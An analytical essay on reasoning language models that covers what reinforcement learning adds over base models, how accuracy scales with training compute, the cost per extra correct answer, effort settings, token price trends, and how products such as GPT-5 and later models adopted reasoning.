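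Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a simpler experiment on 120 harder problems from the AIME. Their base model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 10.0% on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers again, but used the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

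The trained model always began with "Alright". Forcing only this first word on the base model raised its score to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" could not replace them. Making the base model choose its own most likely token at the same places gave only 14.7%. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model.

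Reinforcement learning may still add a good deal, because both hybrids need the trained model running at every step, and a short intervention can redirect everything after it. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the 4% of tokens taken from the trained model nearly doubled the average length of a response, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. For judging whether reasoning models will last, it matters more whether anyone can identify those tokens without doing the reinforcement learning first.

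### Better sampling without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) came close to matching reinforcement learning using only the base model's own probabilities. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (4 in their experiments) and samples in proportion to the result, so likely answers become much more likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single answer. Opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to three answers with 20% each. Sharpening only the choice of opening with a power of 4 gives B a probability of about 84%. Sharpening whole answers with the same power gives A about 84% instead, because A leads to the most likely single answer. Power sampling therefore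 avoids likely openings that lead to many unlikely continuations.

Listing every possible answer is impossible, so the method revises its text instead. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. After ten such revisions, it moves to the next block. In the paper's setting, this took 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

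| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, the subject of the training, and beat it on programming. It also kept its advantage as k grew, while the trained model's curve flattened. However, low-temperature sampling alone closed two thirds of the gap to the trained model on MATH500, so the base model's scores under ordinary sampling were easy to beat. In another comparison, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, reinforcement learning raised the MATH500 score by less than one point and lowered the HumanEval score, so beating it there is weak evidence for power sampling.

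The answers in these tests were also short, averaging 679 tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on the AIME with a limit of 8,192 tokens and found no consistent gain. With power sampling, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems, compared with 20.0% with ordinary sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Better sampling can replace a modest amount of training on short problems, but so far it hasn't replaced training for the long chains of thought that define reasoning models.

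### How accuracy grows with training compute

Khatri and colleagues asked how far a given training method can go. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the accuracy after training compute C, and R₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy climbs. In an invented example, accuracy starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The model reaches 40% after 2,000 hours, 52% after 4,000 and 57.6% after 8,000. Doubling from 16,000 to 32,000 hours adds less than half a percentage point.

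Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later results lay close to the forecast. For a much larger Llama 4 model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 45,000, again with good agreement. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated the uncertainty in A at about 2 percentage points. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of the fits because including them made the fits less stable.

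The ceiling A is specific to a model, a set of problems and a training recipe, and changing any of these can move it. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised A from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Larger batches and a higher limit on answer length also raised it, while many popular refinements only changed how fast the model approached it. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A flattening curve therefore shows only that a particular set-up is nearing its limit, not that reinforcement learning in general is.

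The forecasts also extended only two or three times beyond the data, and they were less dependable on coding and planning benchmarks than on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range they fitted. When they trained for nearly twice as long, a model trained on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming flattened like the S-curve. Anyone who extends such a curve by a factor of ten or a hundred is assuming a shape that the data can't yet confirm.

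### Whether better pre-training would take over

The most direct evidence suggests that reinforcement learning matters more as base models improve, although one might expect the opposite if it mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess, where they could feasibly vary both pretraining and post-training. The models first learned from records of human games, then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally went through reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions.

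Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning also solved more puzzles after the same amount of it. Models pre-trained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. Their gain from each tenfold increase in compute rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data. According to the fitted law, the best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

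Their chess models also provide evidence for both sides of the dispute. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones. For all but the smallest models, it barely raised pass@16, and extra pre-training often raised it more.

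Shen and colleagues found the same relation between the two stages in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. All of this work is on a very small scale. Their extrapolation stops at 10²¹ operations, while pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base took around 3 × 10²⁴, using the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. If the trend holds at that size, elicitation is no reason to expect reinforcement learning to fade.

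Models may come to learn more of their reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes base models that have been through a reasoning stage, and finds that some recent base models can solve difficult tasks without examples if they get many attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested such a stage, placed between pre-training and reinforcement learning, on synthetic problems. With the same total compute, the intermediate stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. Developers who take this approach would teach some of the reasoning earlier and still use reinforcement learning to make the results reliable.

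## Reasoning and non-reasoning models compared on cost and accuracy

A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but a model that writes thirty times as many tokens costs about thirty times as much to run on every question. Reasoning could therefore keep raising accuracy and still be used less, if each extra correct answer cost more than it was worth. The compute claim depends on that cost as well as on how much accuracy improves.

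### Models that share a base

The cleanest comparisons use models built on the same base, one trained to reason at length and one not. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Its data include three such pairs:

| Pair | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
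| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

The 90% confidence intervals don't overlap in any pair. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on this index, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A six-point gap therefore equals about five months of progress at the reasoning models' rate, or a year at the non-reasoning models' rate.

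These pairs are better evidence than the two trends. The non-reasoning trend stops with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it may have been slow partly because companies were putting their effort elsewhere. The pairs are also imperfect, since K2 Thinking came out four months after K2, and DeepSeek-V3 had already learned from the output of an earlier version of R1, which probably narrowed the gap between V3 and R1.

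### What reasoning was worth in training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to express the gain as an amount of training compute in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They call this the compute-equivalent gain and estimate it in three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score within one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
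2. Find the point on the curve where a non-reasoning model would match the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide the compute at that point by the compute that went into the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, GPT-4o would have needed an estimated nine or so times its training compute to match o1. Estimates for several OpenAI and Anthropic models across three science and mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

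The range is wide because outsiders have to guess a lot. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and that o3 came from GPT-4o, although it may have come from GPT-4.1. They had few data points for each curve, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. They also left out other improvements in pre-training, which could make their estimate too low.

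The gain also varied by subject. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores rose a lot in competition mathematics, but hardly at all on a creative writing test and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answers, but they mention exceptions, including an open-ended creative test on which reasoning models did well. Benchmarks favour questions with checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

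A 10x figure for training compute leaves out the cost of using the model. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking, its reasoning mode, switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to extended thinking, but part of the gain from training also came from longer answers.

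### How much comes from longer answers

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* reworked the same data to separate the two. It plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens the model wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the presumed starting model, lay a little below the line.

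Ord attributed the vertical distance from the older model up to the line to training, because the two models are compared there at the same answer length. He attributed the rest of the rise, along the line, to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
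| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The straight line can't continue forever, since no score can pass 100%, and Ord notes that this makes the split between training and answer length on Mock AIME look more extreme. With an S-shaped curve, training accounts for more of the gain on Mock AIME, but answer length still accounts for most of it.

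The arithmetic holds up, and "82% from length" shows how much of the gain users have to pay for with every answer. The figure is little help in estimating how much of the gain was possible without reinforcement learning, and it doesn't mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much. Models of the GPT-4 generation gained little from being told to think longer, and Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use the extra tokens. Most of the 28 points would probably disappear without that training, and would certainly disappear without the extra tokens.

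It also describes just one model from one company, at the first step from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning one. Later training seems to have moved the whole curve. In his other paper, Ord finds that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. He estimates that each step took roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. This was a bargain while reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total training cost. In Ord's example, if the step from o1 to o3 raised that total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, OpenAI paid about 9% more once and saved about two thirds of the tokens on every later answer. Outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning, because the newer models improved in other ways too.

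### The price of one more correct answer

In Ord's MATH figures, the newer model writes 30 times as many tokens as the older one and gets 34 more problems right out of a hundred. If the older model writes 500 tokens per problem and tokens cost $15 per million, a hundred problems cost $0.75 with the older model and $22.50 with the newer one. Each extra correct answer then costs $21.75 ÷ 34, or about 64 cents.

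That average hides a steep rise. The six points from training at equal length add nothing to the bill. After that, the 28 points are spread over nearly five doublings, at about 5.7 points each:

| Step | Extra cost per 100 problems | Cost of each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 tokens | $0.75 | $0.13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | $3.00 | $0.53 |
| 7,500 to 15,000 tokens | $11.25 | $1.97 |

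Each doubling of inference compute costs twice as much as the one before and raises accuracy by the same amount. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis can look like steady progress when the cost of each further point is growing roughly exponentially. Whether the last doubling is worth paying for depends on the problem, since two dollars is a lot to spend on a homework answer but very little to spend on a fault in a bank's software.

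The cost of running a model depends on both the number of tokens and their price. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven popular benchmarks, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and cost $2,767 to test. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on twelve kinds of task and found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in total in 32% of pairwise comparisons, in the worst case 28 times as much.

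### Effort settings in 2026

Most leading models now have an effort setting, so the same network can answer with very different amounts of reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. People working without tools got about 91% right on a sample. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models' scores understate how well they do on everyday questions.

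They gave each model six attempts at every question and no outside tools. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which allows a stricter score based on the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times each, for sixteen correct answers. The table compares each model at its lowest and highest tested effort. The last column shows the extra reasoning tokens divided by the gain in single-try accuracy.

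| Model | Reasoning tokens per question | Right on one try | Sixteen in a row | Tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 to 204 | 94.9% to 97.8% | 74.3% to 92.4% | 6,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 to 6,340 | 79.3% to 91.7% | 35.3% to 67.6% | 51,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 to 2,951 | 91.0% to 93.4% | 65.5% to 73.7% | 118,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 to 6,616 | 90.9% to 95.6% | 63.1% to 80.5% | 140,000 |
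| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 to 9,852 | 96.9% to 96.8% | 86.8% to 85.8% | no gain |

At an assumed $10 per million tokens, an extra correct answer costs $1.40 from Gemini 4 Carbon and less than seven cents from GPT-6.2 Astra. At 100 tokens a second, Carbon's reasoning takes an average of about a third of a second at low effort and 66 seconds at high effort.

Comparisons between companies are rough because each counts tokens in its own way. The single-try scores also have margins of error of about two to four points, so small gains in the last column are uncertain. The amount of computing per token can also vary, since a looped transformer does more for each one.

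Comparing different amounts of reasoning within one model avoids most of these problems. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash got 55.0% of questions right with no reasoning tokens, 81.3% with about 1,000 per question, and 83.8% with 3,473. On easy questions, a little reasoning therefore produces nearly all of the benefit. Each extra correct answer took about 3,800 tokens over the first 1,000 tokens per question, and about 99,000 beyond that.

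More reasoning also improves consistency more than single-try scores suggest. It raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 12 points when the model had to succeed on a single try, and by 32 points when it had to succeed on sixteen tries in a row. An assistant that handles thousands of routine requests may need that consistency more than the ability to solve harder problems. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning over base models was also in consistency.

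These questions are easy, but the curves for hard ones can keep rising for longer. Ord found that several families of OpenAI models followed roughly the same slope on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, as o1's test-time curve on the AIME. Some combinations of model and benchmark level off much sooner.

### Where longer reasoning doesn't help

Reasoning helped much less on questions about pictures. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. Across 18 models, high effort raised the strict score by an average of 28.5 points on questions with awkward constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image.

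A likely reason is that a chain of thought can only work with what the network took from the picture. If the model missed a key on a crowded ring, reasoning longer about the number of keys won't recover it. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score on visual questions rose from 35.9% to 55.7% with more effort. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, although it wrote 23 times as many tokens. There were only 51 groups of visual questions, so part of that drop may be chance.

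Long reasoning can also waste tokens on problems the model has already solved. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that early reasoning models often kept producing solutions to simple sums after their first was correct. This overthinking mainly wastes money and time. At its highest effort, though, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit on 2% of attempts in Humanity's First Exam, and those attempts counted as failures.

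Developers can remove much of this waste through training. Epoch AI points out in its reply to Ord that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

On some tasks, accuracy even falls as the reasoning gets longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. In one task, the question says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the varieties, and asks how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but the longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the irrelevant detail misled them. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but when a question resembled a familiar problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on plausible but misleading clues,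 and a few worked examples largely corrected this.

The researchers built these tasks to expose failures, so they don't show how often longer reasoning makes answers worse in ordinary use. They do show that extra tokens can reduce accuracy as well as add cost. A developer who wants to sell high-effort reasoning has to train models to stop at the right point, or find another way to decide how much reasoning a question needs.

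### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known challenge to reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

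On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were still well below their token limit. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the full method for solving it. Many readers took these results as proof that the models only imitate reasoning.

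Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test counted a failure to write out every move as a failure to reason. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At ten tokens a move, 12 discs take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

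He also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a boat under rules about who may be left together. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people, but the Apple team had counted every failure on those puzzles against the models.

Both objections are sound, but the output limit explains only part of the result. Eight discs take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens by the same count, which is far below the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models still struggled at around eight discs, but could solve solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs. This suggests that the 2025 models had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

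Neither side's results contradict the compute claim in general. The replies did not overturn the findings that reasoning helps on medium puzzles and adds little on the smallest ones. The puzzle size at which one generation of models fails without tools is weak evidence of where later models will fail.

### Cheaper tokens and longer reasoning

*The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report by David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. According to Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese article on the report, Roodman plots how each model's score rises with its budget, then overlays the curves to find the lowest cost of any score at a given date.

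*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. For example, in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents.

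Other estimates vary with what they measure:

- Epoch AI had earlier put the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* arrived at a similar range.
- CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts it at about thirtyfold, using costs per task measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.
- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the listed prices of thousands of models for quality and found a decline equivalent to roughly twofold a year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed that rate considerably.

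The highest figures come from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a particular score, but few buyers switch models every time a cheaper one appears. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Some of the saving comes from shorter reasoning. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini wrote around 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. The GPQA example also suggests shorter reasoning, since four hundredths of a cent buys just 400 tokens at $1 per million. For any fixed task, the case for long reasoning gets weaker as models improve.

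But buyers don't keep using models for the same tasks. Zhu finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running the most capable models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Buyers and developers have apparently spent much of the saving on longer reasoning for harder problems.

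The logarithmic curve helps explain why. If every doubling of length adds the same gain, a buyer should keep adding tokens until the next one costs more than the accuracy it brings is worth. That gives

best length = (value of a correct answer × gain per doubling) ÷ (price per token × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a doubling adds 5.7 points, and tokens cost $15 per million. The best length is then about 5,500 tokens, at a cost of 8 cents. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, the best length grows to about 71,000 tokens, and the cost is still 8 cents. On such a curve, cheaper tokens lead to longer reasoning and don't reduce the bill at all.

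Cheaper tokens strengthen the case for long reasoning wherever more reasoning still improves accuracy. Once accuracy gets close to 100%, there is little left to gain, so someone whose problems the model already solves will keep the saving, while someone with much harder problems will spend it on longer reasoning. Lower token prices matter less to the choice between a long answer from a small model and a short one from a large model, since both become cheaper.

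A lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean faster output. At 100 tokens a second, 5,500 tokens take about 55 seconds and 71,000 take about twelve minutes. When a user is waiting for the answer, time may limit the length of reasoning well before cost does.

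## How deployed products have absorbed reasoning

o1 and R1 both reached users as separate models. Someone who wanted long reasoning chose the reasoning model from a menu, and someone who wanted a quick answer chose a different one. By late 2026 the leading companies mostly sell general models with a control for how much they reason. The product claim has therefore largely failed, because reasoning spread to nearly everything these companies sell.

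### From a menu to a single model

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used one network both to answer immediately and to reason before answering. Users decided whether it reasoned by switching extended thinking on or off. Developers could also cap the thinking at a chosen number of tokens, and the model could stop before reaching the cap.

Alibaba's Qwen team tried a similar design, then abandoned it. Its Qwen3 models of April 2025 could either reason or answer directly. That July the team released separate Instruct and Thinking versions, saying it could get better quality by training them separately. DeepSeek did the opposite a month later, merging its chat and reasoning lines in DeepSeek-V3.1. So in 2025 it was still unclear whether one network could do both jobs without doing either worse.

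OpenAI first used a router to combine a fast model, which answers most questions, with a reasoning model for harder ones (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). The router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and whether answers are correct. The first two signals measure what users like, which may differ from how much reasoning a question requires.

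The router brought reasoning to many people who had never chosen it. A few days after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the share of users using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. But the launch also drew complaints of degraded performance, which many people blamed on the router (Fortune, 2025). Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model and found that some of their questions were going to a weaker one.

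OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge the models "in the near future", but the merger took about a year. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that could reason for longer on hard prompts, as TestingCatalog reported. It kept offering separate Instant models through GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both instant and deeply reasoned answers, and that they could set the amount of thought with a slider. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, without a change of tone.

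### How the 2026 models set the length

The length of a chain of thought now depends on both a setting and how the model responds to the question. OpenAI tells developers that its effort setting guides how much a model thinks. Its values run from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. At the same setting, a model can still write much more for a hard problem than for an easy one.

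maju-tech's developer guide *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026) explains that Claude's effort setting adjusts thinking, visible text and tool use together. OpenAI has a separate control for the length of the visible answer. "Low effort" therefore means somewhat different things at the two companies, which is another reason to compare them carefully.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models also reason for very different lengths at different settings, as their results on Humanity's First Exam showed. OpenAI's benchmark charts label Fable 5, an earlier Claude model, as using "adaptive reasoning", meaning the model itself adjusts how much it thinks.

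In its highest settings, OpenAI has started to add agents as well as longer reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a "max" setting, which gives the model more time to explore alternatives and check its work, and an "ultra" setting, which by default has four agents work in parallel. Ultra is another way of using test-time compute. It uses more tokens in total but can finish sooner than a single very long chain of thought.

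### Altman's "last non-chain-of-thought model"

On 12 February 2025 Altman published a roadmap, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Altman wrote that OpenAI would next release GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, "as our last non-chain-of-thought model". OpenAI then aimed to unify its o-series and GPT-series in systems that "know when to think for a long time or not". GPT-5 would be one such system, incorporating o3, which OpenAI would no longer release as a standalone model. When asked for dates, Altman answered "weeks / months" for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 respectively.

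GPT-4.5 came out about two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) repeated the description and suggested the release might mark the end of an era, because improving models by pre-training alone was running into high costs, a shortage of good data and diminishing returns.

Taken literally, the statement was wrong within two months. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for developers with no reasoning stage. It also released o3 as a standalone model after all. The table covers OpenAI's main text models since then, leaving out most specialised versions.

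| Release | Does it reason before answering? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Yes |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Yes, at low, medium or high effort |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT (August 2025) | Only when the router or the user chooses the reasoning model |
| GPT-5.1 for developers (November 2025) | Optional, and off by default |
| GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 (December 2025 to spring 2026) | Optional |
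| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Optional |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes, from low to max effort |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (autumn 2026) | Yes, from low to max effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (autumn 2026) | Optional |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Yes in tests, but sometimes very briefly |

OpenAI added an option to turn reasoning off, then removed it from some later models. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, explains that GPT-5.1 introduced "none", a setting that performs no reasoning, and made it the default. Earlier reasoning models had no such setting. OpenAI kept "none" for GPT-5.6, but the settings in its *GPT-6 Astra* start at "low". OpenAI's *Model guidance* also rules out "none" and "minimal" for GPT-6.1 Sol, though the faster GPT-6.1 Terra still has "none".

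Altman's forecast was much more accurate about flagships. Every flagship OpenAI has released since GPT-4.5 either reasons or includes a part that does. A model with reasoning switched off is also arguably not a "non-chain-of-thought model", since the same network has been through reasoning training. That training can affect even direct answers, and it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer. By that standard, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5's fast model are the clear exceptions, and OpenAI has mostly kept to Altman's plan since late 2025.

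### What the usage figures measure

The largest published study of usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of tokens at the start of 2025 and more than 50% by November.

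The 50% figure is a share of all tokens, including users' prompts. By then, prompts averaged over 6,000 tokens per request and the models' output averaged about 400, so around 94% of the tokens in an average request were input. The figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how many tokens models use for reasoning.

Measuring use by tokens also gives great weight to programmers, whose requests often contained more than 20,000 tokens of input. If nine people each send 2,000 tokens to a non-reasoning model and a tenth person sends 20,000 tokens of code to a reasoning model, the reasoning model handles 53% of the tokens but only 10% of the requests. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half over 2025, so part of the rise in reasoning models may come from the growth of programming.

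Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of the requests. They classified tokens by model, so tokens from a hybrid model with its reasoning off could still count towards the reasoning share. OpenRouter's customers also choose their models, unlike most people who use ChatGPT. According to Altman's figures from August 2025, 93% of free ChatGPT users did not use a reasoning model on a given day, even after the router arrived.

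OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but a count of users by model no longer shows who uses reasoning once the same model gives both instant and reasoned answers. A better measure would be the share of requests that produce reasoning tokens, and how many they produce.

High usage shows that many buyers find reasoning worth its price and delay, at least compared with the alternatives on sale. This supports the compute claim. It is much weaker evidence for the text claim, because customers can't choose a product that nobody has released, and they would be unlikely to object if a better model kept its intermediate steps in a form other than text. Some users also didn't choose to adopt reasoning, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 when it became ChatGPT's default.

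Customers also switch quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled more than half of open-model tokens in late 2024, but a year later no open model had more than a quarter. Among reasoning models, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro within a few weeks. If a different approach gave better answers at the same price, the current usage of reasoning models would do little to slow its spread.

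### Longer responses, and models that need fewer tokens

Responses got longer quickly in the first months of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated in April 2025 that answers to benchmark questions were getting about five times longer each year for reasoning models and 2.2 times longer for other models. On OpenRouter, the average output rose from about 150 tokens to 400, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning tokens. With an average of only 400, most everyday requests can't involve the thousands of reasoning tokens that models write on hard benchmarks.

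Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens on several kinds of task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its general index at maximum effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. On programming tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

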